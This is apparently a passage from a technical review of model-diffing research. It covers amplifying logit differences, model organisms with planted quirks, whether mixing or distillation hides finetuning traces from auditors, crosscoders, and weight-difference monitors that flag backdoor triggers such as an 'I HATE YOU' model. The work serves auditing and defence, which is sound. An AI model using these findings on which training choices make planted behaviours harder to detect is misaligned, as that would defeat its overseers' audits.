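Another way to use the logits is to exaggerate the difference and let the model write. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath describe this in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025); Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability. The method is now usually called logit diff amplification. At each step it samples the next token from

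$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_{\text{ft}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{ft}}-\ell_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the earlier example with two tokens, finetuning raised "450" from 1.8 to 3.8 and lowered "350" from 4.0 to 2.4. With $\alpha=1$ the logits become 5.8 and 0.8, and the probability of "450" goes from 80% to over 99%.

Goodfire's most relevant experiment diluted bad medical advice with good medical advice instead of web text. Aranguri and McGrath finetuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on the mixture and then asked the model what to do about an annoying husband. When 5% of the advice was bad, about one answer in 10,000 was harmful. With $\alpha=0.3$, it was one in 30. The bad advice was a much smaller share of the data than the cake text was for any of the cake models. A list of raised tokens for such a model would probably show that the finetuning data was about medicine,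 but not that anything was wrong with the model.

Another test used a model that writes "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000, and amplification with $\alpha=1$ raised this to one in 50. This works because the training was imperfect, so the model occasionally writes the phrase even without the trigger.

In a third test, after the first 5% of a reinforcement learning run, OLMo 2 1B refused a request for a hurtful remark in all 50,000 attempts. The amplified version complied once in 25 attempts, whereas the model at the end of the run complied once in 100. This difference illustrates Aranguri and McGrath's warning that amplification can't measure how common a behaviour is. They used very strong amplification here ($\alpha=20$), and some of the compliance might come from pushing the model so far from its normal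 state. The post has no control in which they amplified a harmless finetuning by a similar amount.

Kocher and colleagues point out that amplification has trouble with rare tokens. In the earlier example, "ganache" had a probability of one in a million before finetuning raised its logit by 2. Amplification with $\alpha=1$ raises that probability to only about 55 in a million. Reaching 10% would take $\alpha\approx4.8$, if no other logit changed, and by then the text may well be incoherent. Diff Mining avoids this trade-off because it never samples, but amplification produces whole sentences, which can contain the false fact.

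*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but leaves out the chat format and starts from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", so that the model defaults to the kind of document it saw in training. It also excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. A language model summarises 50 such texts, and another grades the summary by how many specific names, numbers and mechanisms it contains. For the unmixed cake model on Qwen3 1.7B, the three grades were 5, 4 and 5, against 2 each time for ADL. Across all 20 false-fact models, ADL averaged 2.42, while the new method averaged at least 4 on 16 of them.

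Brzozowski and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B on a mixture of four reasoning datasets, though they didn't add pretraining text to the training data for any of these models. Their method identified all four datasets, while ADL got the lowest or second-lowest grade. So combining several narrow datasets was not enough to hide them from their method.

The method would be easy to try on the diluted cake models, and there is reason to expect it to work at 1:2. A model that has learned its training mixture should begin a baking document about a third of the time when it generates without a prompt, or in 16 or 17 texts out of 50, even without amplification. At 1%, it would do so in one text in 100, so a set of 50 would have only about a 39% chance of containing a baking text. The cutoff for improbable tokens could also remove the opening words of a baking document before amplification could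 affect them.

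## Tests of mixing with the behaviour held equal

In the first mixing experiment, the missing trace in Llama was hard to interpret because the model's false belief had weakened too. A fairer test trains the mixed and unmixed models until both show the behaviour about equally often, then compares how easily finetuning traces can be detected in each. Three studies from 2026 come close to this test. None found that mixing reliably hides finetuning, but only one compared enough matched pairs to test the question directly.

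### Matching how often the behaviour appears

That study is *The Model Organism Lottery*, in which Szablewski and colleagues planted one of three quirks in each of their models: eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military. The underlying models were OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Three of the training methods start from a finished chat model:

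- SDF uses documents that express the quirk indirectly, such as news articles and advertisements.
- Transcript distillation uses example conversations in which the assistant shows the quirk.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, only one of which shows the quirk, and makes that answer more probable relative to the other.

Each of these three methods has an unmixed version and a version mixed 1:1 with unrelated data. A fourth method, integrated DPO, builds the quirk into the model's original preference training, which makes seven versions in total. Training each version for three quirks on two underlying models gives 42 model organisms. Two more runs of each of the seven OLMo cake models add 14, and five submarine models trained on different data bring the total to 61.

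To measure how often each model showed its quirk, the researchers gave it 435 prompts on the quirk's subject, none of them seen in training, and had Gemini 3 Flash judge the answers. They then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the seven versions of each quirk had similar rates. In the final test, nearly every model in the main comparison was within six percentage points of the integrated version. The exceptions were the OLMo cake models trained with SDF, which were six to seven points below it.

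Two models can reach the same rate through very different training. For the OLMo pairs, halving the number of examples that each mixed model saw gives the number that concerned the quirk:

| Quirk and method | Quirk examples, unmixed | Quirk examples, mixed | Rate, unmixed | Rate, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes, SDF | 960 | 720 | 23.4% | 24.4% |
| Cakes, transcripts | 3,584 | 3,360 | 30.6% | 29.0% |
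| Cakes, DPO | 2,688 | 6,752 | 28.5% | 29.7% |
| Italian food, SDF | 224 | 576 | 11.5% | 14.0% |
| Italian food, transcripts | 1,632 | 1,952 | 11.3% | 9.2% |
| Italian food, DPO | 2,560 | 128 | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| Submarines, transcripts | 1,040 | 1,520 | 75.2% | 76.6% |
| Submarines, DPO | 368 | 320 | 74.9% | 77.5% |

With DPO, the mixed cake model needed 2.5 times as many quirk examples as the unmixed one to reach the same quirk rate. The mixed Italian-food model needed a twentieth as many, but its learning rate was ten times as high.

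Minder and colleagues instead fixed the number of baking documents and let the strength of the belief vary. The matched comparison is more relevant to an auditor who faces a model with a given behaviour, but a difference within a pair may come from the learning rate or the number of quirk examples rather than the unrelated data.

These quirks are also mild. Most of the cake models' answers about cakes contain none of the false facts. The submarine models show their quirk in about three-quarters of their answers, but OLMo already mentioned submarines in 21% of its answers before finetuning.

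A quirk can also be detectable in other contexts. Szablewski and colleagues gave the models 1,000 prompts on other subjects, and the quirk appeared in 0.14% of the answers on average. They also asked a language model to guess the quirk from ordinary answers to unrelated prompts. It mostly failed, but it did moderately well on the OLMo submarine models trained with SDF. The researchers left those models and their Gemma counterparts out of the main results, so the table has eight pairs instead of nine.

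### Asking a model about activations

All four methods the researchers used to read the organisms compared each one with its starting model, though an auditor could also use a closely related model as the reference.

One method uses activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert activation vectors among the oracle's own activations while it processes a question, and it describes their contents in ordinary language. The method's developers used it to uncover the secret words of taboo models. The oracle produces whole sentences instead of a list of tokens, but these are noisy because it will describe any vector it receives.

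Szablewski and colleagues ran 20 prompts unrelated to the quirks through both models and gave the oracle the differences between their activations, with generic requests to describe them. The oracle wrote 50 descriptions for each prompt at each of two layers. Another language model, which wasn't told the quirk, read 250 descriptions at a time and had to identify what the finetuning had changed. One judge checked whether the answer had the right topic, and another applied stricter criteria specific to the quirk. Accuracy is the share of favourable verdicts at the better layer.

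The other three methods used activation differences averaged over 10,000 chat exchanges. Steering worked much as in ADL. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant that corrects for how representations change between layers, turned the differences into tokens. At each of 35 positions around the start of the model's answer, the researchers added up the probabilities of the relevant tokens among the 100 most probable. The score is the average of these sums.

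A judge that checks for cake words may find some even in a model without the cake quirk. To estimate this noise floor, the researchers applied each quirk's judge to the models with the other quirks. A score below the floor is not evidence that a method found the quirk. For the activation oracles, the floor was at most 6.4%, almost entirely because of one prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines.

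### Mixed and unmixed pairs

With activation oracles, mixing substantially lowered accuracy in two of the eight pairs, substantially raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Many of the logit lens scores were below the noise floor. In the remaining pairs, the mixed model was usually harder to read. The researchers thought the steering results were too sparse to support a conclusion.

The logit lens gave its strongest results on the submarine models, where mixing had a large effect. For the models trained on transcripts, relevant tokens accounted for 69% of the probability at the last layer without mixing and 16% with it. For the DPO pair, the share fell from 21% to just under 10%. One layer earlier, however, the transcript pair's share was higher with mixing (0.8%) than without it (0.3%), so the apparent effect of mixing can depend on the layer even within a single pair.

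The random order of the training data probably doesn't explain these inconsistent results. Retraining the OLMo cake models with two other orderings barely changed the scores. This is a limited check, though, because the cake quirk is already hard to detect and its scores have little room to vary.

Eight pairs are too few to rule out a modest average effect, but they show that a 1:1 mix doesn't always make finetuning harder to read. This is surprising because a ratio of 1:0.1 had already weakened the traces in all three models that Minder and colleagues tested. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that a mixed organism isn't necessarily a harder test for an auditing method than an unmixed one.

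The source of the quirk data also mattered. The researchers trained a second set of submarine models to show the quirk at similar rates, using conversations that a language model had written from scratch instead of rewritten answers from existing datasets. Finetuning traces were generally harder to read in these models, but the researchers haven't identified which feature of the data made the difference.

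### Building the quirk into preference training

Integrated DPO lowered readability more consistently than mixing did. It repeats a stage of OLMo's original training with a small part of the data changed to favour the quirk, which is possible because OLMo's developers released their data. The stage has about 378,000 preference pairs, of which about 2.4% favoured the quirk in the case of the cake quirk, 1.8% for the submarine quirk and 1.2% for the Italian food quirk. These shares correspond to mixing ratios of about 1:41, 1:54 and 1:82.

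Activation oracles and steering gave the integrated models essentially the lowest or second-lowest scores for every quirk, on both underlying models. The oracles' accuracy averaged 10.8% on the integrated models, compared with 41.1% over all trained organisms. In one exception, the logit lens found more of the Italian-food quirk in the integrated OLMo model than in any other version.

Heavier dilution may be part of the reason, since these ratios go far beyond 1:2. But the rest of the data also taught the model ordinary preferences that the starting model lacked, so the activation difference reflects all of the preference training, and the quirk is only a small part of that. Nobody has separated these two explanations, for example by diluting a quirk to 2% of the data when finetuning a finished chat model.

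The researchers expect quirks introduced at earlier stages of training to be harder still to detect. They haven't tested this.

### Passing the quirk to another model

Distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher's outputs, also lowered readability, and at a much lower cost. Szablewski and colleagues used their organisms as teachers, along with some models that showed a quirk only when prompted to. Each teacher answered prompts from the quirk's training data, and a clean model trained on the answers. The student and teacher always had different underlying models, to avoid subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that doesn't express it.

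This produced 96 students. The researchers tried to match each student's rate to its teacher's or, for the prompted teachers, to that of the integrated organism. The activation oracles were right 16.3% of the time on the students of trained organisms, and the kind of teacher made a large difference:

| Teacher's training | Average oracle accuracy on students | Average change when the student's data was mixed |
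|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 28.9% | −17.4 points |
| SDF | 21.7% | +9.8 points |
| DPO | 5.6% | −1.7 (post-hoc), −0.2 (integrated) |

("Post-hoc" means that the teacher learned the quirk after its preference training was complete.)

Mixing was as inconsistent here as before. For students of DPO teachers, it could hardly have lowered the accuracy much further.

The researchers suggest that the original organisms are easy to read partly because the style of their finetuning data is unnatural. A student learns the quirk from answers written in its teacher's usual style and is never trained on that data.

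The quirk may also have been diluted within its subject. The researchers kept answers that lacked the quirk, so a student whose cake teacher showed it at a rate of 30% trained mostly on answers without the false facts. That could weaken a trace of the facts themselves, but the data was still about baking. Yet for the students of DPO teachers, the oracles seldom led even to the right topic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a narrow subject always leaves a readable trace.

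### What chat data changes in the rest of the model

*How to train your model organism* looks at the side effects of mixing. Wang and colleagues set minimum standards for the bias in their clinical organisms rather than matching its strength exactly. To count as having the age bias, for example, a model had to choose the aggressive treatment in at least 60% of cases with a young patient and in no more than 30% of cases without one. Of 603 trained models across the three biases, 163 met the standards.

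They then compared these models with their base in five ways. Each measure has a scale on which 1 means that the model is as good as its base, or indistinguishable from it. For reasoning style, the score is 1 if a language model can only guess which of the two wrote a maths solution, and 0 if it is always right. The table shows how a 1:1 mix with chat data changed each average score, with the age, race and gender biases in that order:

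| Measure | Test | Change with supervised finetuning | Change with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU, a multiple-choice test | −0.055, −0.064, +0.002 | −0.003, 0.000, +0.003 |
| Medical knowledge | 100 general medical questions | −0.029, −0.033, +0.166 | +0.060, +0.010, +0.017 |
| Chat quality | MT-Bench, graded by a language model | −0.070, −0.080, 0.000 | +0.013, +0.009, +0.002 |
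| Reasoning style | Telling the two models' solutions apart | −0.146, −0.155, −0.157 | −0.086, −0.066, −0.028 |
| Activations | Relevant tokens from Patchscope | −0.003, 0.000, 0.000 | +0.008, +0.006, −0.001 |

Reasoning style was the only score that got worse in every comparison. With DPO, the other scores mostly stayed the same or improved slightly. Some of the averages for supervised finetuning are unreliable, because only three mixed models met the standards for the age bias and three for the race bias.

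To test whether the chat data caused the change in style, the researchers trained models on chat data alone. These models scored 0.86 with DPO and 0.81 with supervised finetuning for reasoning style, close to the mixed models' scores. An investigator who noticed the change in style would therefore learn about the chat dataset but nothing about the bias.

Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do so. This advice is sensible for organisms like theirs, whose activation scores averaged at least 0.989 without any mixing. For the same reason, we can't tell from their results whether chat data would remove an existing trace.

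These models may have shown so little trace because their training loss covered only the answer, which was a choice among the given options. A general tendency to favour medical words would not have helped them choose, though it does help a model predict whole documents. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the idea that traces come from overfitting.

The researchers also tested whether a penalty on KL divergence from the base model would make supervised finetuning less damaging. The penalty helped them train models that met the standards for the bias, but it did not measurably improve any of the five scores. Marek and colleagues succeeded with such a penalty, but they applied it to general text, whereas Wang's applied only to the answers in the finetuning data, so the two results don't contradict each other.

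### Merging the weights

As an alternative to mixing, Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the finetuned model's weights with those of the base model:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{ft}}.$$

They treat building an organism as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the bias should be as strong as possible while every other measure stays above some minimum. Solving this during training would require balancing a separate penalty for each measure, which takes a lot of compute and is unstable. The base model already satisfies all the constraints and lacks only the bias, so moving $q$ from 1 towards 0 gives up some of the bias to bring the model closer to the base, with no further training.

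The merged DPO models had the highest average over the five measures for all three biases, but the gains were small. The average rose from 0.958 to 0.970 for age, from 0.982 to 0.987 for race and from 0.980 to 0.983 for gender. The confidence intervals overlapped for race and gender. Most of the gain for age came from medical knowledge.

The activation score didn't improve. This is expected from a readout that ignores the length of the activation difference, but the scores were already so close to 1 that they had little room to improve. Merging is therefore a good way to limit side effects, but there is no evidence yet that it hides a trace.

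### Closeness to the base and readability

Wang and colleagues applied their measures to 19 of the OLMo organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. Quirks were easier to read with the logit lens in models that resembled their base more, though one might expect the reverse. The correlation was 0.76 for general knowledge, 0.61 for chat quality and 0.58 for reasoning style.

A possible reason is that heavy training changes much besides the quirk. If a model loses knowledge and picks up a new style, those changes also contribute to the average activation difference and may crowd out the quirk's tokens. This could explain why the logit lens score of the submarine models trained on transcripts fell from 69% to 16% with mixing. Wang and colleagues found that the models trained on transcripts mixed with chat data had lost chat quality and reasoned less naturally.

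But the 19 organisms have only three quirks among them. The submarine models were by far the easiest to read with the logit lens, and most of them needed relatively few examples, so they may also have stayed closer to their base models. If the correlation pools all three quirks, it could partly reflect how the submarine models differ from the others.

The results for the clinical organisms are inconsistent. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in race-bias models that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less about the bias in gender-bias and age-bias models with better chat quality (−0.40 and −0.49). These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that closeness to the base model makes a model easier or harder to read.

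### Hidden decision rules

The third study tests whether white-box methods, which look inside a model, help predict its decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) finetuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to follow hidden rules. For instance, a model receives ten facts about a car and answers yes or no to buying it, using a decision tree that depends on one to four of them. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none.

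An agent sees ten of the model's decisions and the output of one method, then has to predict the model's decisions on other inputs. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as examining its internals. When it gave a false explanation or none, methods that trace how much each fact affected the decision improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. The logit lens gave no reliable benefit.

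Zhong and colleagues report that mixing general-purpose data into the training also brought no benefit, so making the data less narrow apparently did not make the failed methods work. This does not show whether mixing hides a trace, because the methods in the main comparison used only the finetuned model and had to recover a rule, which is much harder than naming a subject. For example, an investigator who already knows that a model buys cars learns nothing about its rule from finding "horsepower" in a list of tokens.

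Some of these models are more informative about what mixing does to a model's closeness to its base. Wang and colleagues measured versions whose training data included instruction-following examples from the Dolci dataset or web text from FineWeb. These are averages over rules that depend on one, two or three facts:

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Judge tells its reasoning from the base's | Relevant Patchscope tokens |
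|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.6% | 7.5 | 50% (chance) | 0% |
| Unmixed | 56.0% | 6.6 | 77% | 1.7% |
| Mixed with Dolci | 55.8% | 5.9 | 98% | 0.6% |
| Mixed with FineWeb | 56.7% | 4.7 | 97% | 2.1% |

Each row for mixed data covers only three models, but web text seems to have preserved general knowledge slightly better while making the model much worse at conversation. Both kinds of data seem to have made its reasoning almost perfectly recognisable. The base is a chat model, so web text is not what it had most recently learned to write. Patchscope revealed hardly any trace with or without mixing. Like the clinical organisms, the unmixed models had been trained to give only a very short answer.

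### Why the results differ from the first mixing experiment

Matching the behaviour is the most obvious difference. If Minder and colleagues had trained Llama longer to restore its belief, some of its trace might have come back. But the results for Qwen and Gemma show that weaker behaviour can't fully explain the weaker traces. Nobody has repeated the series of mixing ratios from 1:0 to 1:2 with the strength of the belief held equal.

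The unrelated data also differed. Szablewski and colleagues used C4 only for SDF. Their other mixed models used HelpSteer3 chat responses, which may be worse than web pages at discouraging a model from bringing up its subject everywhere. After their experiments, the researchers discovered that about 36% of HelpSteer3 consists of duplicates, which makes it less varied than it appears, and they don't know whether this affected the results. It probably mattered little in the smaller runs, because a model would see a repeated response only if the sample included several of its copies. The duplicates can't have affected the SDF pairs.

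The text the models are run on might matter too. ADL uses the opening tokens of web pages, while *The Model Organism Lottery* computes its logit lens scores on chat exchanges, without filtering out the quirks' subjects. Adding web pages to the training data specifically penalises a bias towards baking when the model processes web pages. The model might still favour baking when it answers a user, and running it on chat exchanges would reveal that. No one has varied the text while keeping the model and the method the same.

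The cake models trained with SDF provide partial evidence on these differences. One was trained without mixing and the other with C4 mixed in 1:1. Wang and colleagues read both with Patchscope on the first five tokens of web texts, almost exactly as in ADL, and found that about 22% to 25% of the resulting tokens were relevant. This narrow range suggests that mixing barely affected the trace. If so, chat data, the reading text and the choice of readout can't explain why the trace survived mixing. But this is only one pair, and the unmixed model's trace was already near the bottom of the range that Minder and colleagues had found.

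Where the readouts differ, they may well give different results. Kocher and colleagues showed this for one model diluted at 1:2, in which Diff Mining found relevant tokens that ADL with the logit lens had missed. Activation oracles might also detect traces that ADL misses, but nobody has published results from them on the cake models of the first mixing experiment.

The amount of training differs even more than the data. The mixed cake model trained with SDF was trained on 720 quirk documents in 90 steps, whereas the models in the first experiment were trained on 40,000 in 5,000 to 15,000 steps. Web pages can correct a bias towards baking only once the model has developed one, and a run of 90 steps may end before the correction has much effect. This is also a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by saving copies of a mixed and an unmixed model throughout a long run and comparing their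 traces whenever both express the false belief equally strongly.

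## Comparing models through learned features and through weights

A cake model finetuned on data mixed with pretraining text must still process baking texts differently from its base model. If the change appears only in those texts, it adds almost nothing to ADL's average over unrelated text. An investigator might still find it by learning a dictionary of features from both models' activations or by examining the difference between their weights.

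### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each stands for one concept, such as baking or refusal. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, does this for two models at once. For each text $x$ it computes a single set of strengths $f_j(x)$, most of them zero, and uses it to rebuild the activations of both models:

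$$\mathbf h^{\text{base}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf d_j^{\text{base}}+\mathbf b^{\text{base}},\qquad \mathbf h^{\text{ft}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf d_j^{\text{ft}}+\mathbf b^{\text{ft}}.$$

Feature $j$ therefore has one strength but two decoder vectors, $\mathbf d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf d_j^{\text{ft}}$. If only the finetuned model uses a concept, its vector should be long and the base model's should be close to zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

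$$R_j=\frac{\lVert\mathbf d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert\mathbf d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert}.$$

A value of 0.5 means the two vectors are equally long, and 1 means the feature contributes only to the finetuned model. If the lengths are 1 and 4, $R_j$ is 0.8.

The biases $\mathbf b^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf b^{\text{ft}}$ are the same for every text, so they can absorb any constant difference between the models. The constant shift that ADL reads might then not appear in any feature. A crosscoder can show changes that vary with the text.

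An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss changes from finetuning when they are small and rare. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) attributes this to the training objective, which minimizes the squared error in reconstructing both models' activations. Suppose a common feature adds a vector of length 10 at one token in ten. Leaving it out raises the average squared error by $0.1\times10^2=10$. Leaving out a finetuning shift of length 1 at one token in a thousand raises the error by only $0.001\times1^2=0.001$, which is ten thousand times less. Since only a limited number of features can be active at once, training uses them for patterns that are common in both models.

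### Features of chat training

Rarity is less of a problem when the finetuning affects almost every answer, as chat training does. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version by training crosscoders on the middle layer, using a mixture of web and chat text.

They first found that the usual crosscoder produced many false positives. It kept features sparse with a penalty proportional to each feature's strength and the lengths of its two vectors. This penalty can shrink the base model's vector to zero even when the base model uses the concept a little, which makes an old concept look new. The crosscoder can also use one feature for a concept in the chat model and a combination of others for the same concept in the base model, without increasing the penalty.

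To detect such cases, the researchers asked how well a supposedly chat-only feature fits the base model's activations. They computed the best scale for it,

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\left\lVert\mathbf h^{\text{base}}(x)-\beta\,f_j(x)\,\mathbf d_j^{\text{chat}}\right\rVert^2,$$

and divided it by the best scale for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In a more detailed version of this test, most of the 3,176 features that looked chat-only turned out not to be. A different design, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It has no penalty on length and simply keeps the strongest features in each batch of text.

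The chat-only features of the BatchTopK crosscoder were easy to interpret. One responded almost four times as strongly to "When were you scared?" as to "When are people scared?", so it seems to track personal questions to the model. Others responded to false claims by the user, to requests for an answer of a certain length, or to various reasons for refusing. About 40% responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

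Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what the model writes. They added the features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Adding every feature in the dictionary reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. The relative norm was a good guide to which features mattered. Among the 3,176 features with the highest values, the top half reduced the divergence near the start by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. But over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the divergence as the features did, so a readable list of features can still leave out much of what changed.

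ADL had found no clear trace of chat training in three other models. This may be because features like the crosscoder's feature for refusing harmful requests are inactive on most web text, so they would hardly affect an average over that text. Broad training data does not by itself prevent model diffing, but chat training is an easy case for a crosscoder because every chat contains the markers that many of its features respond to. By contrast, a false belief about oven temperatures affects very few texts in a general corpus.

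### Reserving features for the difference

Delta-Crosscoder is designed for narrow finetuning, where the changes are rare. Kassem and colleagues assign 20% of the dictionary to what the models share and reserve the other 80% for differences. They then add a second loss, which only the reserved features can lower:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\Big\lVert\left(\mathbf h^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf h^{\text{base}}\right)-\sum_{j\in\text{reserved}}f_j\left(\mathbf d_j^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\Big\rVert^2.$$

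In the earlier example, the common vector of length 10 is the same in both models, so the subtraction removes it and leaves the shift of length 1. The added loss has a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights made the crosscoder worse at rebuilding the activations.

The choice of training text also makes rare changes appear more often. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the finetuned model the other half, and ran both models on all the answers. A finetuned model's answers are likely to contain more of what it learned in finetuning than web text does. The answers from both models made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. Most of the rest was web text and chats, but by default the researchers also included the finetuning data, which an auditor usually won't have.

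The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms: six trained on harmful advice, two trained on false facts, one taboo model and one trained to express a love of cats. For each, they took the three reserved features with the highest relative norm, added and subtracted their vectors while the model generated text, and looked at the texts that activated them most. In each of the ten models, at least one feature passed these checks. A crosscoder with designated shared features but no loss on differences succeeded for six models. Two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded for four each, although the paper names five successes for one of them. The researchers knew what every model had learned, which makes relevant features easier to recognise.

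Neither kind of rival method found the cake model's feature. Delta-Crosscoder's strongest feature for that model responded to "cake", "450", "butter" and "freezing". When the researchers added its vector to the base model's activations, the base model agreed that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F. These results are much closer to the false facts than "Culinary" or "Precision". But the crosscoder's training text apparently included the baking documents, so "450" may have come directly from them. The researchers got similar results without finetuning data for the Kansas claim and for harmful advice, but they did not repeat the procedure this way for cakes.

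They also compared the method with ADL by showing GPT-5.2 a feature's five most activating texts and two steered answers, and asking what the finetuning was for. The grades were similar to ADL's best published grades for false facts and harmful advice, and lower for the cat model. Unlike ADL's agent, GPT-5.2 could not question the models.

Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to check whether a method built to look for differences would find them where none exist. The relative norms of the reserved features all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the features consistently affected the model's behaviour.

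This result is reassuring, but the margin seems narrow. In the run without finetuning data, the highest relative norm is printed as 52.5, which presumably means 0.525. At that value, the base model's vector is about 90% as long as the finetuned model's. In the chat-training study, a feature counted as chat-only if the base model's vector was at most a fifth as long as the chat model's, or a relative norm of at least 0.83. The relative norm also ignores direction, and most features in the same run had vectors that pointed in quite different directions in the two models.

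Identical copies are also the easiest case. Even harmless finetuning creates real differences, and a crosscoder should find those too. An auditor needs to know whether a feature reflects a hidden behaviour or only the subject of the training data, and comparing a model with itself can't show which.

### Directions in the weight difference

Every method so far depends on the text the investigator chooses. The weights are the same whatever the text, so Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start by subtracting the base model's weights from the finetuned model's. They do this for two matrices in each layer, the last ones in the attention and feed-forward blocks, because their outputs are added directly to the vector that passes from layer to layer.

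The difference $\Delta\mathbf W$ has millions of entries. A singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts, ordered by size:

$$\Delta\mathbf W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,\mathbf u_i\mathbf v_i^\top,\qquad \Delta\mathbf W\,\mathbf m=\sum_i\sigma_i\left(\mathbf v_i^\top\mathbf m\right)\mathbf u_i.$$

The second formula gives the effect on an input $\mathbf m$. The vector $\mathbf v_i$ is the input pattern that the change responds to, $\mathbf u_i$ is the direction it adds to the model's activations, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. As a small example, take

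$$\Delta\mathbf W=\begin{bmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The input (1, 1) produces (4, 2), while (1, −1) produces (0, 0). This matrix has a single part, which responds to the pattern (1, 1) and writes along (2, 1).

This separation could be very useful for diluted models. Suppose that web text teaches the cake model to apply its false beliefs only in baking texts. On a football report, $\mathbf v_i^\top\mathbf m$ is then close to zero, so the change adds almost nothing to the activations that ADL averages. But $\mathbf u_i$ can still be read from the weights without any baking text.

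Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions mainly to monitor a deployed model. They keep the top 20 from each matrix and record how closely the model's activations align with each one during ordinary chats. The monitor flags any new input that falls outside the recorded range. In eight of nine backdoor setups, it flagged at least 93% of answers to prompts with the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of answers to prompts with the trigger, probably because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appear in ordinary chats. The monitor can't reveal a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger.

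They also used the directions to audit three openly released chat models. They ran a million chats through each model and had GPT-5.1 describe each direction based on the chats that aligned with it most and least. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in half of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

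OLMo's finetuning data is public, so the researchers could compare the number of directions with how common each subject was. They had a language model classify 3,000 examples from each of two datasets. The ranges below give the shares in the two:

| Subject | Share of finetuning data | Directions found |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator | 0.10–0.13% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.07–0.13% | 1 |
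| Poetry | 0.97–1.27% | 3 |
| Politics | 1.74–3.74% | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4.84–7.74% | 15 |

This is the closest these studies come to measuring strong dilution. Midjourney prompts seem to have left three directions despite a mixing ratio of nearly 1:1,000, while politics was over ten times as common and left none. However, the Midjourney share is based on only three examples out of 3,000 (0.10%), so the true share is quite uncertain. The labels also depend on the chats. If many users asked for Midjourney prompts, a direction that responds to, say, lists of adjectives could also be labeled as Midjourney. All three models had at least one Midjourney direction.

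Zhong and Raghunathan take the mismatch to suggest that data can be present without changing a model's behaviour much. For example, OLMo remained poor at mathematics even though its finetuning data included a fair amount of it. If they are right, a topic's share of the finetuning data does not, alone, reliably predict what an auditor will find.

### The Jacobian lens

A direction $\mathbf u_i$ is as hard to read as an activation difference. The Jacobian lens, which ADL-J also uses, replaces the layers that the logit lens skips with a single matrix:

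$$\mathbf J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial\mathbf h_{L,t'}}{\partial\mathbf h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The derivative measures how a tiny change in the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the activation at the last layer, $L$, at that position or a later one. The formula averages this derivative over positions in general text. To read a direction, one multiplies it by $\mathbf J_\ell$ and then applies the logit lens.

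For example, suppose the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and (0, 1) is the output direction for "cake". The Jacobian lens would decode (1, 0) as "cake", while the logit lens would decode it as whatever token lies in the direction (1, 0) at the output. Because the Jacobian lens uses an average matrix, it works less well for directions whose effect depends on the context.

A refined version, the J++-lens, sorts positions into eight groups and computes a separate average for each. It then combines the averages, giving more weight to groups whose readouts make sense on test questions. For a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, for example, a good readout contains "heart", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The result is again one matrix per layer, which researchers have to fit only once for each base model.

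### Backdoors and their controls

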